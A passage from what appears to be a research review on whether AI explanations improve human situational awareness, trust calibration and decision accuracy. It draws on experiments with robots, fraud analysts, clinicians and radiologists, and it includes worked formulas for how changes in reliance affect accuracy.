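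*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of this model with a simulated robot that carried supplies for soldiers. Participants watched the surroundings for threats while keeping track of the robot. They used four displays. The first showed the robot's state and goals, the second added the main reason for its actions, the third added its forecasts, and the fourth added its uncertainty.

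People understood the robot's reasoning better, predicted its future state better, and trusted the robot more when the display added forecasts to the robot's reasons. Perception scores and workload did not differ significantly, and showing uncertainty brought no further benefit. The gains were moderate, and some of the improvement in prediction probably came from seeing the robot's own forecasts.

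In a summary of this project and another, Chen, Barnes and colleagues reported that operators' performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent. The wider evidence on workload is mixed. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, a 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues found that information about a system's accuracy and uncertainty improved performance and trust, but slowed decisions and increased workload. A 2016 study by Mercado and colleagues found improvements in performance and trust without slower decisions or increased workload.

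The form of an explanation may matter too. In *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, Daronnat (2022) found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on people than prescriptive ones.

Studies of trained operators are especially relevant to high-stakes work. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 ship navigators to interpret the output of an autonomous collision-avoidance system. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, and four versions of the display varied in how much they showed about the system's decisions, plans, reasoning and inputs.

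More transparent displays improved navigators' awareness without increasing their reported workload. They also prevented complex traffic from reducing navigators' comprehension of the system's reasoning. However, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included its reasoning. The Minecraft experts also took longer without reporting a higher workload. A navigator with several minutes before a possible collision may have time for this delay, but a driver may not.

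Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes a systematic review of 17 studies. The overall trend favoured transparency, but the effects on awareness, workload and performance varied with the task, the type of system and how the display presented the information.

The benefits of transparency can depend on the type of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran a series of experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. In the first two experiments, displays showed what automation was doing to individual parts of the plant, for example through controllers and safety interlocks, and crews performed better with this information. In the third, the automation carried out operating procedures and had its own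 displays, and the benefits did not appear.

The third experiment changed both the automation and the way the displays presented it, so either could have caused the different result. The result is still a reason not to assume that transparency will help equally with AI agents that carry out long tasks. An interlock also follows rules that its engineers know, so a display can report them exactly. A post-hoc explanation of a neural network may be wrong about how the network works, and results from transparent automation do not show how operators would cope with such errors.

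### The trade-off between understanding and workload

An accurate account of a complicated system often has to be long. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) describes this problem mathematically and tests it on people.

Suppose a robot is crossing a grid of 25 squares. Each square has a reward between −1 and 1, and the robot seeks the route with the highest total. A complete explanation of its goals would give all 25 rewards. A simpler one would group the squares into regions and colour each region on a heat map. The information-bottleneck method looks for the best grouping:

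maximise: informativeness − β × complexity

Informativeness, written I(Y;Z), is how much a square's region (Z) reveals about its reward (Y). Complexity, written I(X;Z), is how much the region reveals about which square it is (X). Both are measured in bits. If the whole grid is one region, complexity is zero. Two regions of roughly equal size give about one bit, and eight give about three bits. β sets the penalty for complexity, so a higher β produces fewer, larger regions.

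The researchers measured an explanation's error by its distortion:

distortion = average of (reward predicted from the region − actual reward)²

For example, if two squares with rewards of 0.8 and 0.4 share a region, the best single prediction for both is 0.6. Each prediction is off by 0.2, so the distortion is 0.04. Giving each square its own region would remove the error but make the explanation more complex. Each level of complexity has a minimum possible distortion.

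The researchers also grouped squares by an irrelevant feature, such as their column, to produce maps with more distortion at the same complexity. They tested the maps on two grids, one with rewards that changed gradually between neighbouring squares and one with random rewards. A second experiment used rewards attached to colours. The analysis of each experiment included 45 people.

Participants ranked the importance of different features, such as squares or colours, and planned the best route they could. The researchers scored the route like this:

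route score = 1 − (best possible reward − reward of the person's route) ÷ (best possible reward − worst possible reward)

Participants also completed a standard workload questionnaire. The table shows how closely the measures were related, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Task | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and route score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
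| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, gradual rewards | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, gradual rewards | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, stepped rewards | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

People understood the rewards better when distortion was lower. The relationship between complexity and workload was weaker, but it was significant in both experiments when the researchers combined the two tasks and accounted for differences between people. Route planning was probably harder to improve in the colour experiment because people had to transfer what they learned from one display to another. Some also found the best route by guessing.

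Sanneman and colleagues suggest that designers first decide how much workload is acceptable, then choose the explanation with the least distortion at that level of complexity. This is more practical than demanding the most faithful explanation possible. But calculating distortion requires the system's true reward function, which developers may not have for a complicated model.

Distortion resembles unfaithfulness because it measures how badly an explanation predicts what the robot values. But a map can have high distortion just because it has too few regions, and the analysis of understanding did not adjust for complexity. The correlations therefore mix the effects of irrelevant groupings with those of incomplete explanations. Distortion also assumes that people make the best possible prediction from each region, so it measures missing information rather than false claims.

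The result is also unsurprising, because participants had to learn the rewards from the map, and a less informative map was almost bound to produce worse answers. The grid did not change while they worked, and the researchers did not use SAGAT.

### The missing experiment

None of the studies covered here varied how faithful explanations were and then measured situational awareness. This is the main gap in the evidence for the claim that more faithful explanations improve awareness.

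The Minecraft study could be adapted to fill this gap. Some players would see the robot's real decision tree, and others would see a tree of the same size and format with false rules. Players who believed the false tree would almost certainly do worse on questions about the robot's rules, but that result would show little more than that they had read the tree.

The effect of a false tree on awareness of the world is harder to predict. A player who wrongly expected the robot to fetch stone might stop checking how much was in the chest and run out. Another might watch the robot more closely after noticing that it did not follow its displayed rules. A third might be too busy building to look at the tree. The experiment would therefore need separate scores for awareness of the robot and awareness of the world, and a measure of how quickly the team built the house.

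The experiment is feasible in Minecraft because the researchers wrote the robot's rules and can mark every answer. With a neural network, they would first need to establish what caused its outputs, for example by training it to rely on a clue they planted.

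## How a change in trust changes the number of right decisions

People who trust a model more usually accept more of its advice. Whether they then make more right decisions depends on how often the advice is right, so the same explanation can look helpful in one experiment and harmful in another.

### The arithmetic of accepting advice

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether each of many patients has pneumonia, and a model advises yes or no. With only two options, a doctor who rejects wrong advice always ends up with the right answer. The doctor's accuracy is therefore:

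accuracy = p × a1 + (1 − p) × (1 − a0)

Here p is the share of advice that is right. The doctor accepts a share a1 of the right advice and a share a0 of the wrong advice. The gap between a1 and a0 is a simple measure of discrimination, the doctor's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

Now suppose that a persuasive explanation raises both acceptance rates by the same amount, d. The doctor gains from accepting more right advice and loses from accepting more wrong advice:

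change in accuracy = p × d − (1 − p) × d = d × (2p − 1)

The table shows the result when d is 10 percentage points.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy if 80% of advice is right | Accuracy if 40% of advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 85% | 60% | 76% | 58% |
| With the explanation | 95% | 70% | 82% | 56% |

The doctor's acceptance rates for right and wrong advice differ by 25 points in both rows, so by this measure the doctor is no better at telling the two apart. Yet a researcher who tested the explanation with the better model would report that it raised accuracy by six points, and one who used the worse model would report that it lowered accuracy by two. If exactly half the advice were right, as in several of the trust experiments, accuracy would not change.

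Changes that are equal in percentage points can differ on other scales. In the table, the share of right advice that the doctor rejects falls by two-thirds, from 15% to 5%, while the share of wrong advice that the doctor rejects falls by only a quarter. A statistician who compared odds would conclude that the doctor had become better at telling right advice from wrong. Reporting both acceptance rates is therefore more informative than reporting a single score.

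When a decision has more than two options, rejecting wrong advice helps less, because the person may choose another wrong answer. If people who reject wrong advice find the right answer only half the time, accepting advice more often, whether it is right or wrong, improves accuracy whenever more than a third of the advice is right.

Many early results in favour of explanations came from experiments with very accurate models. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight such experiments. In all eight, the model alone was more accurate than the person and model together. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87% of the time. With a model that accurate, anything that makes people accept its advice in another 10% of cases raises their accuracy by about seven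 percentage points, even if it contains no information about the model.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

To separate persuasion from discrimination, researchers often ask people for an answer before and after they see the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, describes two rates that many studies use:

relative AI reliance = (times a person switches from a wrong answer to right advice) ÷ (times the person's first answer is wrong and the advice is right)

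relative self-reliance = (times a person keeps a right answer despite wrong advice) ÷ (times the person's first answer is right and the advice is wrong)

An explanation that only persuades people to follow the model will raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, but one that helps them tell its right answers from its wrong ones can raise either measure without lowering the other. In Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment with tweets, people who saw faithful highlights from the 76% accurate model had a relative AI reliance of 31% and a relative self-reliance of 88%.

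Researchers do not agree on what to call these outcomes. Switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme in the review and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

Two experiments found signs of persuasion. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples switched to right advice more often than people who saw feature scores. But they kept their own right answers less often than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates are very uncertain, with confidence intervals of about 0% to 33% and 1% to 25%.

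*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with AI advice based on several types of input. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of input. But people overrode wrong advice about equally often without explanations (40.0%) and with them (37.7%). The effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. If most of the advice was right, explanations that made people more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong, would produce the same pattern.

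How much people say they rely on an AI only loosely matches how often they follow its advice. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the two had a correlation of 0.43, so self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. People who used the AI's explanations more reported more reliance, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported less.

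Papenmeier and colleagues also found such a gap, which has ordinary explanations. Someone who trusts a model may rarely switch to its answer because they already agree with it. Someone who distrusts it may still follow it because they have no better idea. In the written comments that Bansal and colleagues analysed, 13% of participants reported going with the AI when they could not decide.

### Explanations and combined accuracy

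Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for an experiment in which the model was about as accurate as the participants. People judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a US law school admission test. Some saw the model's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

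On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights for the recommended answer were right 88% of the time. On the other tasks, people with AI help also outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but showing explanations along with the confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy.

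On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Because 84% of the advice on beer reviews was right, accuracy would have improved if people's acceptance of right and wrong advice had risen equally. For the gains and losses to cancel out, acceptance of wrong advice had to rise about five times as much as acceptance of right advice. Explanations therefore seem to have narrowed the gap between the two acceptance rates, perhaps partly because people already accepted most of the right advice and had little room to accept more.

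The book reviews were an exception, because explanations there made people about five points more accurate when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught them to be careful.

The experiment also included a rough test of faithfulness. One group of review readers saw highlights generated by LIME, while another saw convincing phrases that a researcher had picked without consulting the model. The two groups were about equally accurate, although people were more likely to rate the researcher's highlights as useful (for beer reviews, 53% compared with 38% for LIME's). The test was rough because Bansal and colleagues did not measure how faithful LIME's highlights were, and they chose LIME because human judges had preferred its explanations.

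*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern. This meta-analysis combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| People with AI compared with | All results | With explanations | Without explanations |
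|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.25 | −0.21 |

On average, people performed better with AI help than alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites an earlier meta-analysis that also found no significant difference in performance when explanations were added to AI help.

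These averages do not rule out a benefit from particular explanations. The results with and without explanations came largely from different experiments, which used different tasks and models, and effects varied widely between them. Vaccaro and colleagues also recorded only whether an explanation was present, so they would have counted a faithful explanation the same as a random one.

Relative ability mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people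 who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, discrimination may depend more on knowledge of the task than on knowledge of the model.

### Fraud analysts at work

Most of these experiments used volunteers and simple tasks. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed past purchases from a large online shop. They could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

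The researchers measured the money lost to wrong decisions as well as accuracy. They estimated that blocking a legitimate purchase cost the shop 0.8 times its price, and approving a fraudulent one cost 3 times its price. A legitimate purchase that went through was worth 4 times its price, because the customer might return. This gives:

dollar regret = (0.8 × value of blocked legitimate purchases + 3 × value of approved fraudulent purchases) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate purchases)

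The analysts reviewed 500 purchases with each display. The explanations were feature scores from LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP) and a similar method, TreeInterpreter. Two other displays showed randomly chosen features or irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

| What the analysts saw | Dollar regret | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
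| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Details and the model's fraud score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

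The fraud score made the analysts much faster. Adding an explanation did not significantly change dollar regret, accuracy or the amount of fraud caught, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed decisions by about 15 seconds. The analysts were more confident in their decisions with the real explanations than with the score alone. They were less confident with the random and irrelevant explanations, so they noticed a difference in quality, but their decisions were no worse.

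The LIME row shows why accuracy can mislead. Analysts had the highest accuracy with LIME but also the highest regret, although neither differed significantly from the result with the score alone. Only about 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, so approving every purchase would have been about 85% accurate, better than the analysts with any display.

An earlier experiment by Jesus and colleagues (2021), with the same analysts and shop, found that explanations improved accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute this result to its simplifications. Half of the purchases were fraudulent, every error counted equally, and analysts could not pass a purchase to a colleague. The share of fraud can affect the result in the same way as p in the formula. An explanation that makes analysts more suspicious will look better when half the purchases are fraudulent than when 15% are.

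The choice of measure cannot fully explain the different results, because explanations did not improve plain accuracy in the newer experiment either. The researchers changed several other things at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered. They also tested the displays in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP before the random and irrelevant explanations. The analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by the end, which would make the random ones look less harmful than they were.

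### Telling users about a model's limits

Developers could also tell people directly where a model is likely to fail. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK, most of them without medical training. Each person looked at 15 predictions about whether a skin mark was cancerous, each shown with a cancer score, a reliability score and a heat map.

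Beforehand, some people saw no example predictions, while others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. Another group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

People who learned about this weakness trusted the predictions more, with an average rating of about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.67 for people who saw no examples. They also scored higher on a general trust questionnaire, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for factors such as people's general tendency to trust AI.

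The warning may have contributed little to the higher trust. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same kinds of examples without the warning, and trust did not differ significantly between those groups. The extra information may have made the system seem more familiar or its developers more open.

Ventura and colleagues also measured how closely people's trust matched the model's performance. The match did not improve over the 15 cases, and it depended more on which cases people saw than on which introduction they received. This is partly because some of the performance figures came from the cases themselves, so the match would vary even if everyone gave the same ratings. The researchers did not ask people to make decisions with the AI's help, so the study cannot show whether the warning changed how much people relied on it.

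### Explanations that make checking easy

The best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from experiments with maze tasks. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the advice without checking it.

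In five experiments with 731 people in total, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's suggested route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where people also made more right decisions. It did not reduce over-reliance in small or medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same route and so were equally faithful, but they were not as easy to check and were no better than no explanation.

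When the researchers coloured the part of the route after the wall blue, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. In another experiment, people relied less on wrong advice when each right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. That may be encouraging for high-stakes work, but a doctor also needs a way to check the answer.

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally that explanations improve decisions only when they help people verify the answer, and that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant". Anyone can check a highlighted route, like a proof, without knowing how the AI found it. Feature scores show what influenced a prediction, but usually not whether it is right.

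Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier research by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they did just as well without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known. Many of the tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, have no answer anyone could check at the time.

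Many medical decisions have the same problem. For example, a heat map on a chest X-ray can't prove that a patient has pneumonia. Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts test AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of relying on post-hoc explanations, but these tests don't help a doctor with a single new patient.

Faithfulness may still matter for deciding whether to use a model at all, and Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations could help people find a model's faults or predict whether it will work elsewhere. Suppose a faithful heat map shows the doctor that the X-ray network relies on the word "portable", and the doctor becomes 10 percentage points less likely to accept its advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. At a hospital where the network is right 80% of the time, the doctor's accuracy falls from 76% to 70%. On a ward where every patient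 gets a portable X-ray and the network is right only 40% of the time, the doctor's accuracy rises from 58% to 60%. To benefit in both places, the doctor would have to use the explanation to identify where the network fails and distrust it only there.

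## Clinicians using AI explanations

In several experiments, clinicians have often failed to catch a faulty model even when its explanation showed the fault. They should be well placed to notice such faults. A doctor usually knows much more about the task than about the model, and may recognise that a heat map has highlighted the wrong part of an X-ray without knowing how the network works.

### A pneumonia model that looked at bones

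Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised experiment with 457 US hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

Participants reviewed the first two cases without AI. In the next six, they also saw AI predictions, half from a reasonably accurate model and half from deliberately biased ones. About half of the participants also saw heat maps.

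The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The researchers trained it to predict age and presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. On one patient's X-ray, its heat map highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae instead of the lungs.

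That map was probably at least roughly faithful. Bone density falls with age, so bones are useful for predicting age. But heat maps sometimes highlight things that a model ignores, so the map could still be wrong. It was also incomplete, because it highlighted the bones without indicating that age was involved.

Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table adds the reported changes to that baseline.

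| Model | Accuracy with predictions only | Accuracy with predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

Heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased models (the table gives 2.2 because of rounding). This difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points), and the maps could have done slight harm or recovered more than half of the loss.

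The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that most of the loss was in specificity, the share of people without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. The biased models therefore mainly led clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients did not have.

Jabbour told the magazine that the team had meant the biased maps to be obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the predictions. But many may not have known what to look for. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that nearly 67% of participants were unaware that models could be systematically biased, though this figure doesn't measure how many noticed the strange maps.

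Some clinicians may have ignored the maps. Others may have noticed the highlighted bones but concluded that the map was wrong and the prediction was still sound. Training could help the first group look at the maps, but the second group would also need a reason to believe the maps were faithful.

The experiment comes close to directly testing Rudin's claim that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the X-ray network that relied on the word "portable". The result counts against that claim for clinicians busy making a diagnosis. Developers might do better because they can look for a pattern across hundreds of maps, whereas each clinician saw only three biased cases.

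### Right and wrong advice, right and wrong explanations

Jabbour's team designed the biased models' maps to look wrong. In practice, a model can give a sensible explanation for a wrong diagnosis or a poor explanation for a right one. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied all of these combinations with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists.

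Each participant judged 80 X-rays. An AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 images with only the suggestion, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. They rated each finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. They believed each display came from a different AI, but the same network made all the suggestions.

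Three radiologists rated how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations into a less correct half and a more correct half, which gave four cases.

| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice** | Revealing: the explanation helps expose the mistake | Misleading: the explanation makes the mistake look sound |
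| **Right advice** | Confusing: the explanation casts doubt on good advice | Convincing: the explanation supports good advice |

Across all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. When the advice was wrong, however, people who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw text with a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heat map. Misleading explanations were especially harmful in written form, making people about 10 points more likely to accept wrong advice than if they had seen no explanation.

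The same persuasiveness helped when the advice was right but the explanation was poor. In those cases, participants who saw only text explanations were 5.7 points more accurate than those who saw both kinds. Overall, participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone and an average of 63.8% of the time with the other displays.

On average, participants nevertheless ranked text as their favorite and heat maps last, behind no explanation at all. They thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. As with the Minecraft robot, users' ratings were a poor measure of how well a display worked.

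The combined display did best in the revealing and convincing cases, where the explanation was about as good as the advice. Accuracy with it was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. In the misleading and confusing cases, heat maps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation.

The researchers chose the images to give an even spread of correctness ratings, so the experiment does not show how often each case would occur in a hospital. They also made many comparisons, and several had p-values just below 0.05.

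More importantly, they measured the correctness of explanations, not their faithfulness, a distinction they make themselves. Their software, which had learned from real radiology reports, chose a finding first and then wrote a sentence to support it. The sentence could therefore be correct without being faithful to how the software chose the finding, so the results do not show whether more faithful explanations would have helped.

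### A wrong diagnosis from the right part of the image

The four cases suggest that even a faithful explanation can help a doctor tell right advice from wrong advice only if it tends to look different when the model is wrong.

Suppose some explanations look strange to the doctor. The chance that the advice is wrong when the explanation looks strange is:

chance of error = (w × s0) ÷ (w × s0 + (1 − w) × s1)

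Here w is the share of advice that is wrong, s0 is the share of wrong advice with a strange explanation, and s1 is the share of right advice with a strange explanation. If 20% of the advice is wrong, and strange explanations accompany 60% of wrong advice but only 10% of right advice, the chance of error is:

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

If the doctor sees a strange explanation, the chance that the advice is wrong rises from 20% to 60%. If the explanation looks normal, the chance falls to 10%. But if strange explanations are equally common with right and wrong advice, the chance stays at 20% whatever the doctor sees.

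The formula does not include faithfulness. A faithful heat map will look strange when the model relies on something irrelevant, such as the word "portable", but it will usually look normal when the model misinterprets the relevant part of the image.

Suppose two patients' chest X-rays each show a white patch at the base of the right lung. The first patient has pneumonia. The second has a partly collapsed lung, which can look similar. The network gives both patients an 85% probability of pneumonia because of the patch, and a perfectly faithful heat map highlights the patch on both X-rays.

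The map for the second patient is faithful and plausible, but it does not help the doctor, who had probably already seen the patch and needed to know what it was. A doctor who takes the map as a sign that the network has examined the film properly is more likely to make the wrong diagnosis. An unfaithful map highlighting the shoulder might have prompted a second look, but it would have cast the same doubt on the right diagnosis for the first patient.

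A more detailed explanation could distinguish between the two patients. A collapsed part of the lung takes up less space, so nearby structures often shift towards it. If the software reported no such shift, the doctor could check the film and catch the mistake. But the network's prediction may not have taken a shift into account at all, and a heat map would not reveal this.

The bone-highlighting maps in Jabbour's experiment met the condition because they looked very different from normal maps, but that was not enough. Clinicians also had to notice the difference, understand it and act on it.

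### Explanations that are part of the model

Most explanations in medical imaging are post-hoc heat maps, so their unfaithfulness could explain the poor results. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model whose explanations come from its own calculations. The model estimates gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed) from an ultrasound image of the fetus's head.

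The model compares parts of the new image with parts of images from its training data. It then weights the similarities to choose an age range, usually of about two weeks. The explanation shows the matching image parts, for example where the fetus resembles a 30-week fetus in the training data.

The model uses these comparisons to make its estimate, so they have a stronger claim to faithfulness than a post-hoc heat map. But the model has 65 stored image parts, too many to show a clinician, so the researchers removed the weaker connections and displayed four parts per estimate, which covered 80% of the model's reasoning on average. The network also uses its own numerical measure of similarity, so two image parts that it treats as alike may look quite different to a person.

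Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from 65 images, first alone, then with the model's estimates, and finally with the explanations as well. At least 24 hours passed between stages.

| | Alone | With estimates | With estimates and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
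| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The model's estimates greatly reduced the clinicians' errors. Adding explanations did not significantly change their accuracy, trust or agreement with the model. Nicolson and colleagues also measured reliance by how far people moved towards the model's estimate:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − model's estimate)

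If a clinician first estimates 30 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 26 and then revises to 27, the weight is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. The average weight was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, again not a significant difference.

The effect of explanations varied widely between clinicians, which the averages don't show. Six became more accurate when they saw explanations and four became less so, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

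Much of this variation may come from how closely people followed the model, which had an average error of only 9.4 days by itself. One clinician went from agreeing with 49% of its estimates to agreeing with 98%, and became 7.1 days more accurate. Another, who wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", went from 97% to 69% and became 4.4 days less accurate. The explanations could have caused changes like these just by persuading clinicians to follow the model more or less often.

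The study was too small to rule out a useful average benefit. The researchers compared the stages as if different people had taken part in each. A paired test, which uses each person's own change, gives a p-value of about 0.35 and a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The explanations always came last, so practice could have contributed to any improvement. The task was also unusual, because sonographers normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye.

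Still, the result weakens the objection that explanations fail only because they are post-hoc. Some clinicians found these explanations confusing even though they came directly from the model. One wrote that the heat maps and boxes often "bore no relationship to the test image".

### Explanations that doctors have corrected

Developers can make explanations less confusing by adjusting them to fit medical knowledge. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) did this for a neural network that recommends insulin doses. The researchers started with a method related to SHAP that scores pairs of features as well as single ones. Specialists then reviewed the explanations, and engineers added penalties for those that conflicted with medical knowledge.

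In one case, doctors had halved a patient's lunchtime insulin, and the patient's blood sugar after lunch had risen. According to the original explanation, this combination lowered the recommended dose, which specialists considered unreasonable. According to the adjusted explanation, the combination raised the dose.

The adjustment changed the explanation but not the network. If rising blood sugar after an insulin cut really did push the network toward giving less insulin, the original explanation revealed a dangerous fault and the new one hid it. But the original explanation may have been inaccurate, because the method estimates its scores from a sample of altered inputs. In that case, the medical rules could have made the explanation more faithful. The share of explanations that specialists rated fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%, which shows that the explanations became more plausible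 and medically correct, but not whether they became more faithful or hid a fault.

Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 patients. Their doses differed from those set by specialists by an average of 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the AI's recommendation, and 0.89 when they also saw the adjusted explanations. The last improvement was not statistically significant. The clinicians' confidence rose at each step, from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10.

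For ten cases, the researchers also shuffled the explanations without telling the clinicians, so that features appeared with the wrong scores. With these faulty explanations, AI help was less beneficial and sometimes harmful, especially for the less experienced clinicians.

This is some of the most direct evidence that bad explanations can harm medical decisions, but the harm cannot be attributed to unfaithfulness alone, because shuffling also made the explanations medically wrong and implausible. The benefit score also combined accuracy and confidence, so clinicians who became less confident after reading shuffled explanations could score worse without choosing a worse dose.

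### Trials of written explanations

Clinicians increasingly get advice from language models. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. One group had no AI help. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

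Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, by 12.2 percentage points over the group without AI, 7.2 points over the group with short answers and 9.7 points over the group with lists.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors, but the rates at which people followed its advice only partly support this. The ranges in the table cover cases with both right and wrong explanations, and the figures for lists refer to the first diagnosis.

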